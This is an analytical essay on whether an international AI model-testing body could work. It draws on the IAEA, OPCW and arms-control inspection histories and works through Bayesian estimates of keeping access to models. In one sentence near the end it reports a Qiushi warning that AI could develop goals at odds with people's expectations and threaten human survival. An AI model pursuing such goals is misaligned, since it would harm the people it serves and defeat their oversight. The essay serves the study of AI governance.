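The limits on these agencies' powers lasted longer than their early delays. The IAEA's first rules let states restrict who could inspect and where they could go. Later agreements widened the inspections but still concentrated on what states declared, a gap that Iraq exploited. The test-ban commission has likewise never gained the power to inspect that its treaty promised. For the AI institutes, the number of models they have tested in three years may matter less than what they have no right to see, such as a model that a developer uses only internally.

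### Are the famous agencies a fair sample?

Histories like these over-represent agencies that survived. The IAEA is famous partly because it lasted, and few people remember the secretariat for the names of drugs. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that states dissolve major organisations considerably less often than minor ones, although it identifies 21 major ones that have died since 1815. Anyone who studied only well-known bodies would probably overestimate how long a new one will last.

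The same mistake has misled scholars. According to Lewis, a 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman helped to spread the idea that agencies are almost immortal, because it found that only 27 of 421 American agencies had closed. But Kaufman looked only at the agencies that existed in 1923 and those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that opened and closed in between. Lewis included short-lived agencies from the period he studied and found that more than half of the agencies in his data had closed.

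Counting every organisation deals with this objection to claims about survival, but not to claims about performance. No similar list scores every technical inspectorate, past and present, on how well it did its job three and ten years after it was founded. Claims about what makes such a body effective therefore still depend on a handful of histories, and another choice of cases could suggest different lessons.

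### Does AI move too fast for this?

The IAEA made its first inspection about five years after it was founded, and it took 34 years to discover its most serious weakness and another six to approve a remedy. In just two years of tests by the UK institute, AI models became much better at hacking. If an AI oversight body developed at the IAEA's pace, the models it had planned for would be long out of date before it finished writing its first rules.

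The IAEA's slow start is a strong objection to copying its timetable, but most of the delay was political. Once the superpowers agreed, a working group produced a much better inspection system within a year. In 1970 and 1971, a committee open to all the agency's members settled the inspection rules for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in about eight months. In 1991, inspectors were in Iraq six weeks after the Security Council asked for them. The UK AI institute has also shown that a government can build a capable testing team quickly.

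States could avoid some of the delay by starting before every government has agreed, as the test-ban commission did, or by starting with a small group. Euratom, the nuclear body of six Western European countries, was running its own inspections while the IAEA's members were still arguing about whether to have any.

However, Euratom's early start kept the IAEA out of most of Western Europe until 1978, because the US agreed in 1958 to rely on Euratom's inspections for the nuclear material it supplied. Fischer considers the effect on the Soviet Union the most serious consequence. The Soviets would have no view of West Germany's nuclear industry, the one they distrusted most, so they had no reason to help the IAEA build its inspection system. An AI testing body made up only of America's allies could begin work sooner than a worldwide one, but it might give China the same reason to obstruct anything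 broader.

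## How far does a national record carry over to an international body?

The national institutes' technical lessons would apply to an international body almost unchanged. For example, a scoring program that misses correct answers will miss them whoever runs it. The institutes' experience of access, secrecy and political pressure is a weaker guide, because an international body would answer to many governments and have no developers under its own jurisdiction.

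### Six differences

Legal basis is the most obvious difference. The UK and US institutes needed only a decision by their own governments, but an international body would need an agreement between states, and such agreements are slow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency's founding. The IAEA also depends on its members' consent and cannot enforce its rules alone, and any AI counterpart would probably face similar limits, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). An international body would therefore be harder to start, and could be easier to run only if its members passed laws obliging developers to cooperate.

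Most decisions would be harder for an international body because it would have many members, some of them rivals. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, has a 41-member executive council, and the US-Russian commission for the START nuclear treaties decides by consensus, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the think tank Chatham House, warns that consensus at the UN can reduce an AI agreement to whatever its least willing member accepts. But rivalry also makes results easier to believe. If American and Chinese testers both sign a report on a model, other governments have less reason to suspect either of them.

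On control over developers, the British record is a better guide to an international body than the American one. CAISI belongs to the government that can order American companies to withdraw a model, while the UK institute tests American models from abroad. An international body would be closer to the UK institute's position, so its task would be harder than CAISI's and about as hard as the UK institute's, unless the US joined and accepted limits on its own powers.

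An international body would also have more difficulty getting secret information, because its members would choose what to share. But it can benefit from several countries' intelligence services. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, notes that the IAEA received satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and that intelligence from members led it to seek a special inspection in North Korea. Under the draft, the US and China would each keep an independent verification effort alongside the joint agency, so neither would have to rely on the agency alone, though both might keep their best information to themselves.

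Hiring could be easier or harder for an international body than for a national institute. It could recruit from every member state, including those that cannot afford their own institute. But it would still have to compete with AI companies for staff, as the UK institute did when it opened an office in San Francisco to be near the talent there, according to *AI Safety Institutes*. The most sensitive posts would be the hardest to fill, because a member state that shared secrets would want a say in who could read them.

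Finally, a treaty body's mandate would be harder to change than a national institute's, which would protect unpopular research but delay tests for new dangers.

### If allies struggle to share, can rivals do it?

A sceptic could build the following argument on the American and British record:

- Close allies have more reason than rivals to trust each other with sensitive models.
- In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from Britain, one of its closest allies.
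- Therefore rivals such as the US and China will not give each other access either.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will limit the capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. This view of rivals is an old one in arms control debates, and the institute's paper cites Colin Gray's 1992 book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

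But rivals may accept inspection because they distrust each other. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She argues that states which expect each other to cooperate can often do so informally, without monitoring, while states which feel sure their adversary will cheat sign nothing. A state that has become unsure about its adversary may risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring. Her example is the 1987 treaty in which the US and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Neither side knew whether the other's politics had really changed, and she thinks those doubts probably made the treaty possible. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, also finds that states have achieved arms control in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

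If Vaynman is right, we can learn little from a loose arrangement between allies about the stricter one that rivals might accept. The White House's request also didn't test mutual inspection, because it didn't concern a deal in which each side opened its laboratories to the other.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, applies similar reasoning to AI. She proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI taking over a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on which kinds of development to slow or pause if those signs appear. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that it makes sense to comply.

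How detectable is that? Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a way to work it out. In their model, a state that has promised not to arm may try to do so secretly. The attempt costs *k* and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it fails, the other side still detects it with probability τ. *G* is what the cheater gains from success, and *S* is the value of keeping the deal, which it loses if caught. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a deal can hold if

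[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the expected loss from being caught, and the right side is the expected profit from trying. With the invented values *S* = 10, *G* = 30, λ = 0.1 and *k* = 1, the expected profit is 2 and the expected loss is 1 + 9τ, so the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least one in nine. Inspectors could miss most attempts in any one period and still deter cheating.

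Inspection can reveal more than whether a state is cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it feared the US would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had something to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which governments could monitor through espionage without letting inspectors in.

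AI is hard to inspect in this way. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains that inspectors must look more closely when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and that they learn more secrets when a technology is part of many other systems. It concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but narrower controls on developing superintelligence might. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of material, and that a nuclear-style agency for AI would need something comparable.

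Mutual distrust is a good reason to accept an inspectorate that checks a limit on computing power, but a much weaker reason to accept a shared testing laboratory. Counting the chips in a data centre is a little like counting warships, since it need not reveal what the chips have produced. Testing a rival's best model without its safeguards would show the testers what that rival can do.

### Would a common body bend less?

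Supporters of an international body can draw a more favourable conclusion from the national record:

- Governments bend their institutes' work to suit themselves, as Britain did when it dropped bias and the White House did when it halted CAISI's reports.
- No single government could do this to a body that belonged to many.
- Therefore states need a common body.

Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) supports part of the case for an international agency. It says that the institutes exist to give governments an independent scientific understanding of AI's risks, and that British policy has changed sharply since the first one opened. A commentary from the National University of Singapore also supports an international agency, but for a different reason. It calls for the agency to build on the Network and spread expertise beyond wealthy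 states.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because a country could protect its own institute instead. The Tony Blair Institute has proposed making the UK institute a technical body independent of ministers. It would not be a regulator, since with regulatory powers it might lose the trust its work depends on.

A common body could also give in to its most powerful member. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, shows how this happens when an agency leaves enforcement to others. In 2021, the OPCW found that Syria had violated the ban on chemical weapons and suspended some of the country's privileges. Russia supported Syria, and the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, did not impose tougher measures. In 2024, the US determined that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, but by that November the OPCW had not officially investigated.

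The OPCW still reached a finding against Syria, although a powerful state prevented stronger punishment, whereas in the Ukrainian case there was no official finding to enforce. A testing body mainly produces findings, so it could still do its job under the kind of obstruction that protected Syria, but not if a member kept it from testing a particular model. An international body would probably be safer than a national institute from a minister who disliked research on bias, but it might be no safer if its strongest member wanted to hide a flaw in a model made by one of that member's companies.

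### What voluntary access says about a treaty

Someone who favours a treaty can also try to set aside the September suspension:

- The UK institute saw unreleased models because the developers and the US government allowed it to.
- A treaty would make access a legal obligation between states.
- Therefore the loss of voluntary access proves little about access by treaty.

Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, accurately describes the British arrangement as "a system of patronage" by American companies and reports that officials suspected it also depended on the US government. A treaty could be quite different. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes one that would require audits of models, information security and company governance once development passed a set amount of computing power. A network of national institutes would oversee these audits, so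 the institutes would keep their expertise and gain a treaty mandate.

But anyone who dismisses the suspension because access was voluntary should also treat the British institute's years of early access to American models as weak evidence that a treaty body would get such access.

But states break off treaty access too. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the US. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that states had already abandoned several other agreements, including the 1987 missile treaty that Vaynman uses as her example. Wasil points out that the US left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, two years after it took effect. States can also decline the IAEA's deepest access from the start, because its stronger protocol is voluntary.

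Still, refusing access has more serious consequences under a treaty. A state that blocks inspectors has to break or leave an agreement that other governments signed, and they can respond together. Several countries kept supporting the Iran deal after the US withdrew, though renewed American sanctions weakened it substantially. The White House broke no agreement when it made its September request, and the public learned of it from the press. Voluntary access is therefore some evidence about treaty access, because the developers' home state can end either one, but the consequences of ending them differ.

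### What success among friends says about China

The last argument is about membership:

- The Network's members are nine countries and the EU, most of them friendly democracies, and China has never belonged.
- They have cooperated on tests that threatened no member's security.
- Therefore their success proves little about a body that includes China.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists three obstacles to Chinese membership of an international AI agency: general antagonism with the US, Chinese objections to US controls on chip exports, and Western fears of espionage. According to the paper, an agency of US allies is more likely, and the chip controls could encourage countries to join. Wilkinson and colleagues see resistance from both countries because, in their view, the US has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home,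 and China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes.

An international body that includes China need not do everything that allies do together. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests that a group built around the US and China would suit standards that build trust and set a minimum level of safety, such as incident response plans. Such plans would not require either country to show the other its unreleased models. The paper leaves thresholds for dangerous models to like-minded states.

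Washington and Beijing also show signs of interest. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026, a day after meeting President Xi, Trump said the two agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The Chinese government's short account of the meeting gives little more detail. That same week *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slower development. These statements are evidence that the subject is open for discussion, but not that either country would admit inspectors.

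The argument therefore holds for shared tests of unreleased models. It is weaker for incident reporting, and it hardly applies to the Network's technical lessons, because Chinese and American testers would need to agree on token limits and grading rules just as British and Singaporean testers did.

### An update with invented numbers

These arguments differ mainly over how much a national case should change one's view of an international body. A worked example, in which all the probabilities are invented, makes that choice explicit.

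Suppose an international body is initially given a 50% chance of keeping its access to models through a dispute with the developers' home state. Suppose also that a suspension like that of September 2026 had a probability of 0.3 if such a body would keep its access and 0.6 if it would lose it. The suspension is then half as likely in the first case as in the second (a likelihood ratio of 0.5), so the odds that the body would keep its access fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and the estimate falls to 33%.

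That calculation treats the British case as fully informative, although Britain had no treaty and the new body might have one. Suppose the case has only an even chance of being informative, and that if it is not, the suspension had a probability of 0.45 whether or not an international body would keep its access. Averaging the two possibilities gives probabilities of 0.375 and 0.525, so the estimate becomes 0.375 ÷ (0.375 + 0.525), or about 42%.

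| How informative the British case is | Chance of the suspension if the body would keep access | Chance of the suspension if it would lose access | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly informative | 0.30 | 0.60 | 33% |
| Even chance | 0.375 | 0.525 | 42% |
| One chance in five | 0.42 | 0.48 | 47% |
| Certainly not informative | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% |

Which row applies depends on how the body is designed. For a testing group of American allies with no treaty, the British case is close to a direct precedent, and an estimate near 33% would be reasonable on these numbers. If the body were instead based on a treaty that the US had ratified and written into its own law, the British case would be much less relevant and should barely change the estimate.

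The question also needs to define precisely what counts as keeping access, because the White House reportedly reversed its request within three weeks. If a body can lose new models for three weeks and still count as having kept its access, the British episode is hardly evidence that an international body would lose it.

### Several events with one cause

There were other bad signs in 2026 besides the September request. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, as RUSI describes, and the EU's cybersecurity agency then waited months for Mythos. Counting all three as separate pieces of evidence and applying the ratio of 0.5 to each would lower the odds to 1 to 8 and the estimate to 11%.

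Multiplying the likelihood ratios in this way would be a mistake, because it assumes that each event is independent evidence. The June order caused part of the delay in the European agency's access, so that part has already been counted. The June order and the September request are more distinct, since they came from different offices and had different stated reasons, but the same administration made both decisions. Once it had shown in June that it was willing to cut off foreigners, a later restriction became more likely, whatever the prospects of an international body.

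Suppose the June order alone lowered the estimated probability that an international body would keep its access from 50% to 33%. Given that order, the September request might have a probability of 0.8 if the body would keep its access and 0.9 if it would lose it. The request would then lower the estimate only to 31%. If the request were instead treated as independent of the order, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, the estimate would fall to 20%.

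Anthropic and OpenAI both gave the UK institute early access to models, but they could do so only while the US government tolerated it. Because both companies depended on the same government, their cooperation is not two independent pieces of evidence that a foreign tester can count on access.

Cases with different causes provide more evidence. Russia's decision to stop nuclear inspections had nothing to do with American AI policy, so it is independent evidence, although missiles are a less relevant subject. The most useful new case would be a different home state's response to a request from foreign testers. If China allowed or refused them access to an unreleased Chinese model, its decision would add more evidence than another dispute between Washington and London.
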